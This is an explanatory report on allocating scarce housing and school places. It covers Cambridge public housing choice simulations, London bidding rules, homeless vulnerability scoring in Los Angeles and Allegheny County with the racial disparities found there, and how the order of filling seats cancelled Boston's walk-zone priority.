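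According to the 2019 estimates, half of applicants would accept a flat in any of the 13 developments. They reported an average income of $14,489, but after accounting for hidden resources and debts, their means outside public housing were worth only $5,122 a year. Another 15% would accept three developments or fewer. Those who would accept only one had means worth about $25,700. Refusals can screen out people with better alternatives only if those people are more selective, as they are in these estimates.

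In the model, Waldinger treats eagerness for a flat as a sign of need, although some households may simply like public housing more than others. Waldinger notes that this assumption maximises the simulated targeting gains from removing choice.

### What happens when Cambridge removes choice

Waldinger then simulated how other cities' rules would allocate Cambridge's flats among its applicants. In the simulation with choice, applicants pick one development and wait for it, while in the one without choice, they must take the first flat that becomes free. Neither gives priority by income. The estimates changed between the draft and the published version of *Targeting In-Kind Transfers Through Market Design* (2021), so the table gives both.

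| Outcome | 2019, choice | 2019, no choice | 2021, choice | 2021, no choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average tenant income | $18,252 | $16,903 | $16,953 | $14,217 |
| Tenants in their first-choice development | 52.3% | 7.7% | 58.1% | 8.9% |
| Tenants in extreme need | 44.6% | 46.9% | 29.7% | 35.5% |
| Yearly value of the flat to its tenant | $15,243 | $10,406 | $22,318 | $14,617 |

"Extreme need" means that a household would have only $10 a day to live on outside public housing. The value of a flat is the cash payment that would make the tenant equally well off. The trade-off between this value and targeting is larger in the published version than in the draft. Removing choice lowers the value by 35% instead of 32%, but it improves targeting by reducing average tenant income by 16% instead of 7%.

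Choice also leads to more segregation. In the 2021 simulations, the share of tenants with a Black head of household ranges from 42% to 100% across the developments if applicants choose, and from 52% to 64% if they do not. The cash value of a flat to its tenant does not include any wider harm to society from this segregation.

Letting people choose a neighbourhood, but not a development, houses even more people in extreme need than removing choice altogether (37.6% compared with 35.5%). Waldinger's explanation for a similar result in the draft is that desperate applicants can shorten their wait by picking a less popular area, which makes them less likely to drop out before their turn. They cannot do this when everyone faces the same wait.

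### Why the Los Angeles combination fails in Cambridge

An authority can also target poorer people directly by putting them first. The 2019 draft compares priority for people who earn less than $15,000 a year with priority for those who earn more. The last column shows the value of a flat to its tenant divided by its cost to the public, which Waldinger estimated as the market rent minus what the tenant pays.

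| Who goes first | Choice | Average tenant income | Tenants in extreme need | In first-choice development | Value per public dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower earners | Yes | $13,505 | 51.9% | 41.6% | $0.77 |
| Lower earners | No | $9,200 | 56.6% | 7.0% | $0.53 |
| No income priority | Yes | $18,252 | 44.6% | 52.3% | $0.82 |
| No income priority | No | $16,903 | 46.9% | 7.7% | $0.55 |
| Higher earners | Yes | $22,326 | 40.0% | 45.1% | $0.75 |
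| Higher earners | No | $23,619 | 38.2% | 8.7% | $0.57 |

Giving lower earners priority while keeping choice lowers the income of the tenants selected by much more than removing choice does, and loses far less value. An authority that wants to reach poorer people should therefore start by giving lower earners priority, and remove choice only if it wants to reach even poorer people.

To compare all the systems, Waldinger used a standard family of social welfare functions:

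f = [(ỹ + EV)^(1−λ) − ỹ^(1−λ)] / (1 − λ)

Here ỹ is what a household has to live on outside public housing, EV is the cash value of its flat, and λ is how strongly the planner favours redistribution. If λ is 1, logarithms replace the powers. At λ = 0, a dollar counts equally whoever receives it. At λ = 1.2, a dollar for a household with $10,000 counts as much as $2.30 for one with $20,000.

When the planner puts little weight on redistribution (a low λ), the best system in Cambridge lets applicants choose and gives no priority by income. As λ rises, the authority should first give priority to lower earners, then begin to restrict choice, and at very high values remove it. Priority for higher earners without choice is never the best system, because a planner who cares little about redistribution has no reason to accept the poor matches that come from refusing choice, and one who cares a great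 deal would put lower earners first. The calculation already counts the extra rent that better-off tenants pay, which is too small to make up for the lower value they get from a flat.

According to the survey of authorities, Los Angeles used this combination. In the PROGRESA study's terms, no welfare weights in this family would make it the right policy for Cambridge. Los Angeles officials may still have chosen it to reward work or to fill vacancies quickly, aims that the formula leaves out. Applicants in Los Angeles may also have different tastes and alternatives from those in Cambridge.

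Income is only a rough proxy for need. By the 2019 estimates, a planner who knew every applicant's real alternatives could fill 80% of the flats with people in extreme need, compared with 56.6% under the best-targeted system in the table. Many authorities use more detailed categories, such as homelessness, domestic violence or a very high rent burden.

The available flats limit how much priority rules can change who gets housed. *Allocation of the Limited Subsidies for Affordable Housing* found that giving a group priority in Cambridge sometimes greatly raised its chances of getting a flat, but that the effect depended on whether its members wanted the available flats and whether enough were the right size. The NYU Furman Center's *Allocation of the Limited Subsidies for Public Housing* extended the work to Detroit and Phoenix and found similar limits on shifting flats between families, older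 people and disabled people.

### How far the Cambridge results can be trusted

The simulations assume that nobody changes their income to gain priority. A family earning just over $15,000 would have a reason to work less or to leave some earnings off the form. Waldinger argues that the family would have to keep this up for years, but had no data to test whether families would do so. The model also assumes that applying is no burden, so the same households apply under every rule.

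The results depend on what applicants believe about waiting times, which nobody recorded. The main model assumes that they understand the average waits and plan carefully. In the 2021 appendix, Waldinger tried four variations. Three change the assumption about how people choose, including one in which half of applicants ignore waiting times, and the fourth requires every household to spend a minimum amount on housing. Across the four, removing choice lowered the yearly value of a flat to its tenant by 28% to 39% and average tenant income by 13% to 17%.

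The taste for redistribution that would justify removing choice varied much more. With no income priority, the required λ ranged from about 1.7 to about 4. A planner would take $3.20 from a household with $20,000 to give $1 to one with $10,000 at the lower figure, and $16 at the higher. The trade-off is therefore well supported within Cambridge, but how strong the taste for redistribution must be to justify removing choice is uncertain.

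Arnosti and Shi raised a deeper objection to an earlier draft. The model measures people's alternatives with the logarithm of income, which probably gives need a light tail. In their theory, a light tail favours choice, so the finding that choice does more good overall may partly result from the formula. They suggest trying a square root instead, but none of the four variations in the 2021 appendix does so.

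By the 2021 estimates, about 24% of applicants stop responding immediately and the rest leave at about 22% a year, so only about three in ten would still answer a letter after four years. The simulations assume that every household is equally likely to drop out, which may matter most for the poorest applicants. Kim (2020), in *Failing the Least Advantaged*, found that the way local authorities run housing voucher waitlists disadvantages applicants without stable housing, who tend to be poorer. If the same is true of public housing, long lists select partly for having a reliable address, and the simulations overstate how many of the neediest people get a flat.

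### Refusal limits and weekly bidding

*Choice Errors and Choice Restrictions in Public Housing Allocation* (Naik and Thakral, 2026) studies London and compares two ways of restricting choice when applicants make mistakes. In the first, which about 92% of British councils use, the council advertises each week's vacancies together, applicants express interest in a few of them, usually up to three, and each home goes to the interested applicant with the highest priority. The second is an American-style list that offers homes one at a time and removes people who refuse too many.

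A small example shows one drawback of the British system. Two applicants both value one home at 1 and another at 1/3, and value any home half as much for each step they wait. The less attractive home is available now. The better one arrives at the next step with a probability of one half, and otherwise at the step after that. Waiting for it is worth ½ × ½ + ½ × ¼ = 3/8 to the applicant with higher priority, which is more than 1/3, so that person waits under both systems. The other applicant moves into the less attractive home immediately under the American rule and gets 1/3, but under the British rule has to wait for the weekly round to close, which halves the value to 1/6.

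Naik and Thakral estimated the effects in practice by combining vacancy records from a large London council with a choice experiment involving 587 current or recent social housing residents. If everyone chose perfectly, applicants would gain an average of £2,300 under the American rule and £2,150 under the British one. The British rule was better for the tenth of applicants with the highest priority, because they could hold out for a good home, but this slowed the queue for everyone below them.

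The comparison changed when applicants made mistakes. Those who misjudged their chances wasted bids on homes they were unlikely to get, which did much more harm under the British rule. Impatience helped almost everyone under that rule, because high-priority applicants accepted homes sooner and the queue moved faster. These are simulations of one council over five years, but they suggest that an authority needs to know what mistakes its applicants make, as well as its priority rules, to tell whom its list will favour.

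## Los Angeles and Pittsburgh: scoring homeless people for supportive housing

American homelessness services try to measure need directly, rather than learning about it from which homes applicants are willing to wait for, as housing authorities do. The services interview people or search their government records, turn the results into a score, and use it to help decide who gets one of the few available homes.

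The federal government sets the stated aim. Since 2012, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) has required communities that take its homelessness funding to assess people in a standard way and prioritise the most vulnerable, according to *Coordinated Entry System Triage Tool Research and Refinement* (CESTTRR), a 2023 study by researchers at the Los Angeles universities USC and UCLA. HUD lets each community choose its own assessment tool, according to *Fresno Madera Continuum of Care Coordinated Entry System Matching Assessment Tool Development* (Hedrick, Ward and colleagues, 2025).

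The scores matter most for permanent supportive housing, which combines a long-term subsidised home with services such as case management. *Toward AI Matching Policies in Homeless Services* (Johnston, Koumoundouros and colleagues, 2025) reports that Los Angeles had more than 75,000 homeless people in January 2024 but only 22,266 permanent homes in its homelessness system, most of them already occupied. In KCRW's *Karen Bass introduces new system for homeless housing*, a non-profit director says that before the city introduced scoring, homes tended to go to whoever could best navigate its housing bureaucracy.

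### How an interview becomes a score

Los Angeles chose the VI-SPDAT, a questionnaire that two consulting groups released in 2013. The Markup's *How We Investigated L.A.’s Homelessness Scoring System*, by a news organisation that analyses technology, explains how case managers calculate the adult score:

1. They read out questions on four subjects: housing history, risks, daily life and health.
2. They group the answers into 16 components, each worth 0 or 1. For example, a person gets one point for "risk of harm" by answering yes to either of two questions. One is about having been attacked since becoming homeless, and the other is about having threatened or tried to harm oneself or someone else.
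3. They add a point if the person is 60 or older.
4. They add up the points, which gives a total from 0 to 17. A total of 8 or more leads to an assessment for permanent supportive housing.

Every component carries the same weight, and a second yes within a component adds no points. Someone attacked once by strangers therefore gets the same point as someone who faces violence every week.

The total also depends on what people are willing to tell a case manager. Suppose Ana has 6 points from other questions. She has also survived an assault, drinks heavily and has a diagnosis of depression. She could reach 9, which is enough for supportive housing, if she mentions all three, but she stays at 6 if she mentions none of them.

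Illness is easier to report after a doctor has diagnosed it, and a person who has never seen a psychiatrist has no diagnosis to mention. People who avoid hospitals get no point for using emergency services. *The Datafication of Care in Public Homelessness Services* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research which found that very vulnerable people cannot always speak up for themselves. It also cites evidence that workers sometimes reassessed clients to justify a match when the score differed from their own judgement.

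Los Angeles policymakers told Johnston and colleagues about similar behaviour. Clients may know that a high score leads to housing, and case managers want their clients housed, so some answers exaggerate clients' difficulties. The score can therefore favour people with a determined case manager, which is close to the problem scoring was supposed to solve.

### Los Angeles's scores by race

The Markup used a public records request to obtain scores from January 2016 to October 2022. After excluding families, it had 139,931 assessments of single adults and young people. Among adults, 32% of White people had high scores, compared with 28% of Latino people and 26% of Black people. The gaps shrank slightly when The Markup adjusted for age, sex, veteran status, year and part of the county.

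Black adults scored lower than White adults on every component. The largest gap was in substance use, where 35% of White adults and 24% of Black adults got a point. The gaps for physical health, mental health and use of emergency services were 7 or 8 percentage points. Among young people, the largest gap was in mental health, at 45% compared with 30%.

These figures do not show whether the scores were wrong. White people in the sample may have used drugs more often, or they may have been more willing to admit it or more likely to have seen a doctor. Researchers need a measure of vulnerability from outside the interview to tell these explanations apart.

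The data also contain many more scores of 8, the threshold for supportive housing, than of 7. Case managers may have raised borderline clients' scores to 8, but The Markup did not investigate the difference.

The Los Angeles Homeless Services Authority (LAHSA), which ran the system, acknowledged "troubling racial disparities" in the scores. It said researchers had found that the tool could favour some racial groups, but that housing placements did not show this effect. The Markup could not properly test this claim because its data gave only each person's latest status. Higher scorers were more likely to be matched with a home they had not yet moved into (over 33% of adults who scored 17, compared with under 9% of those who scored 11).

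Some evidence supports LAHSA's position. According to Johnston and colleagues, a committee that LAHSA set up found that Black clients received supportive housing at rates equal to or higher than those of other groups. The same committee found that Black clients returned to homelessness much more often. If the interview understates how vulnerable Black people are, the system may also choose the wrong individuals among them, even while housing the right number.

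### Whether the score measured vulnerability

Unlike The Markup, the USC and UCLA researchers had an outside measure of vulnerability. They worked with service providers, public agencies and people who had been homeless to define it as the risk of an "adverse event" that would appear in county records, such as jail, hospitalisation, a psychiatric hold or death. The Markup reported in a follow-up article that, by this measure, the VI-SPDAT was "not much more accurate than a random guess". The researchers also found that it was biased in favour of White people.

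Inconsistent interview results may be part of the problem. According to NLIHC's *Research Identifies Limitations to Reliability of Service Prioritization Decision Assistance Tools* (2025), a 2025 study of the tool in Utah found that its questions did not work well together as a measure of one thing (poor internal reliability). Scores agreed better when the same provider repeated the interview than when a different one did. They became less reliable over time, most sharply between six months and a year, but agencies commonly reassess people only once a year. A longer version of the questionnaire was more reliable, perhaps because the people who administer it receive more training.

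The redesigned Los Angeles tool has 19 questions, chosen partly for how well they predict adverse events. Former clients and service providers reworded most of them. For example, a question about being forced or tricked into doing things would come with a promise that answering yes will not lead to punishment. In a pilot with 18 case managers and 49 clients, the CESTTRR team found that people were comfortable with the new wording. The pilot was too small to show who would get housing under the new tool.

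While the new tool was being developed, Los Angeles changed how it used the old one. Under the Los Angeles Coordinated Entry System's *CES Permanent Supportive Housing Prioritization and Matching Guidance* (2023), matchers ranked everyone at or above the threshold by how long they had been homeless or enrolled in a programme. An adult with a score of 8 no longer automatically ranked below one with a score of 17. Case managers could also put forward people with scores below the threshold at a case conference.

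The guidance reduced the influence of a poor measure but added conditions that have little to do with vulnerability. People had to be enrolled in a participating programme and, in most cases, to have identification and proof of their social security number on file. For a new building with 50 homes, officials would invite about 100 eligible people to apply and process their applications in the order they arrived, so the final choice could depend on who completed a form fastest.

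Officials also worried about empty homes, and a motion at the Los Angeles City Council (2025) called for a more flexible matching process to fill them quickly. By December 2025 the threshold had come down, and the Los Angeles City Council's *Housing and Homelessness Committee Report* (2025) asked whether this had raised occupancy. Filling homes quickly is reasonable, but it favours people who are ready to move in, and the most vulnerable people often are not.

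In 2026 Los Angeles is replacing the adult VI-SPDAT with the redesigned questionnaire, now called the Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT). LA County Homeless Services and Housing's *Los Angeles Housing Assessment Tool (LA HAT) Training* (2026) lists staff training scheduled for April and describes the tool's purpose as assessing vulnerability to possible adverse events.

### Allegheny County's three predictions

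Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, went further in 2020 and stopped interviewing most people for their score. Former clients had complained that the VI-SPDAT interview took 45 minutes and could bring back traumatic memories. The county had also found in 2018 that the scores did not significantly predict who would return to homelessness services.

Cheng, Drayton and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithm-Assisted Decision Making and Racial Disparities in Housing*, describe the replacement, the Allegheny Housing Assessment. It consists of three machine learning models, each of which predicts whether one event will happen to a person in the next 12 months:

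- a stay in jail
- a hospital admission for mental health or addiction treatment, paid for by Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people with low incomes
- four or more emergency room events paid for by Medicaid.

The three models use county records from jails, courts, child welfare, health services and earlier shelter stays, along with age and gender but not race. Each model gives a score from 1 to 20. The county sorts each score into a band, adds the three bands together and converts the total into a final score from 1 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk. Someone with a moderate risk of all three events can therefore score as high as someone with a very high risk of one.

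The two tools selected quite different people. Cheng and colleagues calculated what the new score would have been for people who had taken the old interview. The correlation between the old and new scores was only 0.22, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match.

### Who disappears from the records

Under the Allegheny assessment, people count as vulnerable if they are likely to appear in jail or Medicaid records within a year. These events are serious, and using records means that a frightened or confused person does not have to argue their own case. But records give an incomplete picture of hardship. People may look safe if they are assaulted repeatedly but never go to hospital, if they have untreated schizophrenia and avoid every public service, or if Medicaid does not cover their hospital bills.

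Death is not one of the three events either, although the Los Angeles team included it in its definition. If a man freezes to death without having gone to jail or hospital, the Allegheny models count this as a year without an adverse event. Whether someone goes to jail depends on the police as well as on that person, so people who sleep in a more heavily patrolled neighbourhood may get higher scores than equally vulnerable people elsewhere.

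The county loses contact with some people after scoring them. Staff try to update each person's details every 45 days. If they cannot reach someone who is not in a shelter or an outreach programme, they take that person off the waitlist. People with no phone or fixed place to sleep are presumably the hardest to reach.

The county's fallback for people with few records is a short survey made up of the VI-SPDAT questions that best predicted risk. Staff must use it if a person has been in the county's database for less than 90 days, has recently moved to the area, has not lived there consistently or is fleeing domestic violence. The county then uses the higher of the survey score and the score from the records.

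### Equal scores and unequal service

Cheng and colleagues studied 6,542 assessments of single Black and White adults from 2018 to March 2022. The table's last row shows the share of assessments that led to enrolment with a housing provider. Enrolment gives a person access to help but does not guarantee a home.

| | Black, before | White, before | Black, after | White, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
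| Average VI-SPDAT score (1–16) | 7.5 | 8.4 | – | – |
| Average Allegheny score (1–10) | 6.5 | 6.3 | 7.1 | 6.6 |
| Took the fallback survey | – | – | 11.8% | 24.5% |
| Enrolled with a provider | 14.5% | 17.6% | 19.5% | 23.3% |

The old interview gave White clients higher scores. The new models score the two groups about equally. After the change, people with higher scores on the new assessment became more likely to get help, but the gap in enrolment persisted, at 3.1 percentage points before the change and 3.8 after.

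The fallback survey accounts for much of the remaining gap in enrollment between White and Black clients. White clients were twice as likely to take it, largely because the county had poorer data on them. Among those who took it, 30.0% of White clients enrolled with a provider, compared with 15.4% of Black clients. The implied enrollment rates for people whom the county assessed from records alone were similar, at roughly 21% for White clients and 20% for Black clients.

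Using the higher of two scores also gives people who take the survey a second chance at a high score. Cheng and colleagues found that the two scores were unrelated. If each were equally likely to be any number from 1 to 10, a single score would be 9 or 10 in 20% of cases, but the higher of the two would be in 36%. In practice, clients with scores of 1 to 3 from the records typically got higher ones from the survey. Using the higher score may be a fair correction for missing data, but a person with a full record and a low score that is just as misleading does not normally get the same chance.

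Some programmes can also give priority to people who have a disability or meet the federal definition of chronic homelessness, and White clients were more likely to meet one of these criteria. After adjusting for these differences, Cheng and colleagues estimated that Black clients who took the survey had about half the odds of enrolment that White clients had. The calculation used only 371 assessments, so the estimate is also compatible with no gap.

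The study cannot isolate the new tool's effect because the pandemic changed housing policy at about the same time as the tool arrived. One of the study's four authors led the tool's development, which they disclose. But the finding does not favour the tool, and the county could comment on the paper but not block it.

### Ranking by risk or by benefit

The VI-SPDAT and its replacements are designed to identify the people most likely to come to harm, but none predicts how much a home would reduce that harm. The CESTTRR team acknowledges that some people with high scores may do well with less intensive help, and that some with low scores may need supportive housing.

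Suppose a city has one supportive flat and one short-term rent subsidy to divide between two households. The table gives invented figures for each household's chance of becoming homeless again.

| Household | With the flat | With the subsidy | Reduction from the flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| B | 20% | 50% | 30 points |

Household A is at higher risk whatever it receives, so ranking by risk gives it the flat. The expected number of households that become homeless again is then 0.6 + 0.5 = 1.1. Giving the flat to household B lowers this to 0.7 + 0.2 = 0.9 but raises household A's risk from 60% to 70%. If the city forbids any change that raises a household's risk by more than 5 percentage points, it has to give the flat to household A and accept the higher expected total.

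In 2019, Kube, Das and Fowler used records from homelessness services to estimate how households would fare with different services, then reallocated places to reduce the number of families who became homeless again. According to a summary by Cheng and colleagues, they found that adding fairness constraints could make the allocation less efficient by increasing the number who returned to homelessness.

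A later design by Tang and colleagues (2023), based on Los Angeles data, places people in queues for supportive housing, short-term rent help or services alone, to maximise the number who leave homelessness permanently. Johnston and colleagues report that it would have helped about 300 more people to leave, an increase of 2%. The gain was the same under either of two fairness rules. How much a fairness rule reduces the gain depends on the rule and the population.

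These results are estimates from past records, and nobody ran either system on real clients. Caseworkers may have known things about people that they did not record. If they tended to give supportive housing to people with unusually severe problems, those people might do badly afterwards and make the housing look less useful than it was. Predicting benefit also depends on knowing how people are doing after they move in. The policymakers Johnston and colleagues interviewed said that agencies often do not check this, and described the Los Angeles data as "horrible" and "messy".

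In *Against Predictive Optimization* (2023), Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan argue more broadly against ranking people by predicted risk. They use the term "predictive optimization" for systems that predict a person's future with machine learning and base a decision about that person on the result. They argue that accurate predictions do not necessarily lead to good decisions, that the outcome a model predicts often differs from what officials care about, and that people have little chance to contest the result. They think developers should have to justify such systems before anyone uses them.

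Allegheny's assessment is open to the first two criticisms. A past client may have stayed out of jail because the county housed them. A model trained on this outcome without accounting for the housing could rate similar people as low-risk, and the county might then refuse them housing. The three predicted events also leave out much of what most people mean by vulnerability.

There are two good replies. First, a county with too few homes has to choose somehow, and the old interview predicted harm poorly and depended on what people disclosed. Second, HUD asks communities to put the most vulnerable people first, even if others would gain more from housing. Ranking by risk serves that aim if the score measures how badly someone would fare without help. The criticism of what Allegheny measures is therefore stronger than the criticism of ranking by risk.

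### What Los Angeles policymakers wanted

Johnston and colleagues interviewed 13 people who advise LAHSA or represent leading service providers, and showed them the two versions of the Tang design. One equalises the share of each racial group that gets supportive housing, and the other the share that leaves homelessness. Most participants were open to an AI tool that assisted human matchers, but they disagreed on which objective it should use.

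One participant preferred housing every group at the same rate, because estimates of success would reflect which groups had received help in the past. Another pointed out that not everyone needs supportive housing, which is a reason against equal rates.

A city can rarely house equal shares of two groups and also get equal outcomes for them. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 40% of people in each leave homelessness without supportive housing. With it, 80% of the first group and 60% of the second leave. If the city houses 25% of each group, 50% of the first group and 45% of the second leave homelessness, an average of 47.5%. To make these rates equal with the same number of homes, the city has to house about 17% of the first group and 33% of the second. The rate for both groups is then about 46.7%, slightly below the original average.

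Neither objective is the same as housing the most vulnerable people first, and other pressures can override all three aims. One participant said that staff had to house a particular person if a politician asked them to, regardless of that person's score. Several mentioned that undocumented people cannot get permanent supportive housing, however vulnerable they are.

### How scarcity magnifies a small gap

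When homes are scarce, strict ranking can turn a small difference between groups into a large relative gap. Moon and Guha measure the relative gap between two groups as

R = G₁ / G₂

where G₁ and G₂ are the shares of each group that get housing. A value of 1.26 means that people in the first group have a 26% higher chance.

They illustrate this with October 2024 shelter data from a large North American city. In their example, the city can house 5% of the shelter population and gives families priority over single adults. Refugees are more likely than others in the shelters to be in families, so 5.5% of refugees get housing compared with 4.4% of everyone else, although the rule does not mention refugees. This difference of about one percentage point makes refugees 26% more likely to get housing.

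If the city reserves 70% of places for families and 30% for single adults, refugees' advantage falls to 13%. Moon and Guha chose these shares arbitrarily, and other shares would give a different figure. Narrowing the gap this way also means housing fewer families, which conflicts with the city's aim if it believes families are more vulnerable.

Suppose Los Angeles houses high scorers first and chooses at random among people in the same category. The top category contains 32% of White adults and 26% of Black adults. If there are enough homes for a quarter of that category, 8% of White adults and 6.5% of Black adults get one, so White adults are 23% more likely to be housed. If there are enough homes for the whole top category and half of everyone else, the shares are 66% and 63%, and White adults are only 5% more likely to be housed. But the gap in percentage points grows from 1.5 to 3, so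 an official who looks at that gap could conclude that scarcity makes the system fairer.

Los Angeles may have fewer homes to offer in future. On 11 June 2026 HUD announced that it would immediately suspend all funding to LAHSA and the wider Los Angeles homelessness system. LAHSA sued HUD over the suspension later that month (Schrank, 2026, *LA's lead homelessness agency sues HUD, challenging suspension of funds*). LAHSA's *Impacts of Federal Funding Cuts to the Los Angeles Homeless Services System* (2026) counts 6,221 households in permanent supportive housing that depend on the HUD funding. If those households lose their homes, many will need a new assessment and will compete with everyone already waiting.

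## Boston's walk-zone seats: how the order of filling places cancelled a policy

Boston's public schools gave each child a lottery number and gave children living near a school priority for half of its seats. From 2005 to 2013 this priority had almost no effect, because the software filled the seats in an order that cancelled it. The schools did not score children, so the problem differed from the one in homelessness services, which can house the wrong people because a score measures vulnerability badly.

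### The 1999 compromise

In *Minimalist Market Design*, Sönmez (2023) traces the policy to a 1974 desegregation order that required Boston to bus more than 17,000 children. In 1988 the city adopted a plan that let families rank schools within one of three large zones. Children in a school's walk zone had priority for its seats, within limits that kept each school racially balanced. An elementary school's walk zone was roughly the area within a mile of it (Pathak and Shi, 2013, *Simulating Alternative School Choice Options in Boston*).

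The Boston School Committee, which governs the city's schools, removed race from the plan in 1999. Without racial limits, local children could have taken every seat at a popular school. Some residents wanted the city to return to neighbourhood schools, while others wanted families to keep a real choice. The committee reduced walk-zone priority from all of a school's seats to half. *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2013) quotes the committee's reasons: full priority would limit access for families who had no school nearby or too few seats in their area, but the policy should also recognise families who wanted a local school. The superintendent hoped that the plan would satisfy both sides.

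### How deferred acceptance assigns places

In 2005 Boston began assigning children with deferred acceptance, an algorithm that the mathematicians Gale and Shapley published in 1962. It works as follows:

1. Each child applies to the first school on their list. Each school provisionally holds the applicants with the strongest claims, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest.
2. Each rejected child applies to the next school on their list. The school compares its new applicants with the children it already holds, keeps those with the strongest claims and rejects the rest. A child can lose a provisional place at this stage.
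3. The process repeats until no school rejects anyone. The provisional places then become final.

Suppose three schools, North, South and West, have one seat each. Ella and Finn both want North most and South next, while Grace wants South most and West next. Ella has priority at North, and Finn has a better lottery number than Grace. In the first round, North holds Ella and rejects Finn, and South holds Grace. Finn then applies to South, which takes him and drops Grace, who goes to West.

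Finn lost nothing by listing North first, because deferred acceptance is strategy-proof, which means that no family can gain by misstating its preferences. Boston told parents on the application form to list schools in their true order of preference. Under Boston's previous algorithm, a school considered children who had ranked it first ahead of everyone else, so Grace would have kept the seat at South and Finn would have done better to hide his real first choice.

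The standard version of the algorithm gives each school a single priority order for all its seats, but Boston's schools had two kinds of seat. The school system's software team therefore treated each school as two schools, each with half the capacity. Because families ranked schools, not halves, the team also had to decide which half a child would apply to first. It sent local children to the walk-zone half first. Sönmez notes that this choice may have seemed natural and unimportant.

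### Ten seats and twenty applicants

An invented example shows why the order of filling seats mattered. A school has 10 seats, 5 of them walk-zone seats and 5 open to everyone on equal terms. Ten local children (L1 to L10) and ten children from elsewhere (E1 to E10) apply. The lottery happens to rank them alternately, as L1, E1, L2, E2 and so on.

| Rule | Walk-zone seats go to | Open seats go to | Local children admitted |
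|---|---|---|---|
| No priority | – | L1–L5, E1–E5 | 5 |
| Walk-zone seats first | L1–L5 | E1–E5 | 5 |
| Open seats first | L4–L8 | L1–L3, E1–E2 | 8 |
| Priority on every seat | L1–L10 | – | 10 |

Filling the walk-zone seats first admits the same ten children as a lottery with no priority. L1 to L5 have lottery numbers good enough to get in without priority, but they take all the walk-zone seats. The next local child, L6, is 11th in the lottery, behind the five outside children who take the open seats.

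If the school fills the open seats first, L1, L2 and L3 get places on their lottery numbers alone. The walk-zone seats then go to the next five local children, three of whom would not have got a place without the priority.

Once the walk-zone seats are full, the five remaining local children have bad lottery numbers and are outnumbered by the ten other children competing for the open seats. Dur, Kominers and colleagues (2018), in *Reserve Design*, call the first disadvantage "random number bias" and the second "processing bias". Drawing new lottery numbers for the open seats would remove only the first. The five local children would then win a third of those seats on average, so the school would admit about 6.7 local children in total. If the school filled the open seats first, it would admit 7.5 on average.

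Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sönmez (2025), in *Immigration Lottery Design*, give formulas for a visa system that works in a similar way. Applied to a school with q seats, of which r are walk-zone seats, and a large pool of applicants of whom a share s are local, the expected number of local children admitted is

walk-zone seats first: max(r, s × q)

open seats first: r + s × (q − r)

These formulas assume a single lottery and enough local applicants to fill the seats. Under the first formula, the walk-zone seats guarantee local children at least r places, which helps them only if fewer than r would have got in by lottery. For example, if 30% of applicants to the ten-seat school were local, filling the five walk-zone seats first would raise the expected number of local children from three to five, but it would make no difference if half the applicants were local.

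Many Boston schools were in this second position. In simulations for the city, Pathak and Shi found that the walk-zone share affected overall results only when it was around 50% or higher. Open competition alone would have filled about half the places at most schools with local students.

### Re-running Boston's real applications

To measure the effect across the city, Dur and colleagues re-ran the assignment under different rules, using families' actual rankings and lottery numbers from 2009 to 2012. Their version of the algorithm reproduced 98% of the city's assignments. Because families have no reason to misstate their preferences under deferred acceptance, the economists could reasonably assume that the rankings would stay the same under another rule.

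Removing walk-zone priority would have changed the assignments of only 3% of applicants to grade K1 (kindergarten for four-year-olds), 4% to K2 (for five-year-olds) and 1% to grade 6. Giving local children priority for every seat would have changed 19%, 17% and 10% of assignments, so families' preferences do not explain the small effect. The economists repeated the calculation with 500 other lottery draws and got almost the same averages.

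The next table shows the share of all applicants who would get a school in their own walk zone under each rule.

| Grade | No priority | Boston's actual system | Open seats first | Priority on every seat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | 46.2% | 47.2% | 54.8% | 57.4% |
| K2 | 47.2% | 48.5% | 54.5% | 56.5% |
| 6 | 39.1% | 39.7% | 43.2% | 44.5% |

About a quarter of K1 applicants got no place in this round, which lowers all the percentages for that grade. Among K1 children who got a place, 63% went to a walk-zone school under the actual system.

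Filling the open seats first would have put 640 more K1 children in walk-zone schools over the four years. The actual system differed slightly from a strict walk-zone-first order because of how it treated some applicants with siblings at the school. In K1, switching from the strict order to open seats first has 73% of the effect of going from no walk-zone priority to priority on every seat. The figure is 74% in K2 and 67% in grade 6. The order of filling seats therefore mattered almost as much as the number of seats with priority, which was all the public argued about.

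Dur and colleagues also found that if the school had filled the open seats first, making between 5% and 10% of its seats walk-zone seats would have produced Boston's actual results. They therefore describe the policy as closer to a 10-90 compromise than a 50-50 one.

The order in which places were filled made almost no difference to how many families got their first choice. In Dur and colleagues' working paper, 43% or 44% of K1 applicants got theirs under every rule compared, including no priority and full priority. The rule mainly affected which children got their first choice, so an official who monitored only that share would not have noticed anything wrong.

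### Two ways to favour local children

The economists proved that, under deferred acceptance, a school never admits fewer local children when it turns an open seat into a walk-zone seat. They also proved that this holds when the school fills a walk-zone seat later, by swapping its position with that of an open seat further down the order.

A city can therefore help local children by giving them priority for more seats or by filling the same walk-zone seats later. Boston's policy specified the priority and the percentage of seats it applied to, but not the order in which seats were filled (the precedence), so it did not determine how large the advantage would be.

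Both results apply to one school at a time. Adding a walk-zone seat at one school can reduce the number of children across the city who attend local schools. A child who loses an open seat there applies to another school and may displace a child who lives near it, and that child may then displace a third elsewhere. Dur and colleagues construct an example with three schools and seven children in which the total falls from four to three. Such examples need carefully arranged preferences. In the Boston data, adding walk-zone seats and filling them later each increased the citywide total.

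### What Boston did when it found out

In a speech in January 2012, Mayor Thomas Menino promised to send children to schools closer to home. He said that on any street, "a dozen children probably attend a dozen different schools". The speech began a year of debate, with more than 70 public meetings and contributions from over 3,000 parents.

Some supporters of neighbourhood schools suspected that the assignment system was failing local children, but did not know why. Local children had priority for half of the seats and could compete for the rest, so they should have filled well over half of the seats at popular schools, but their share stayed at around 50%. The school system, also unaware of the cause, proposed five plans that would reduce competition from outside the neighbourhood by letting families choose from fewer schools.

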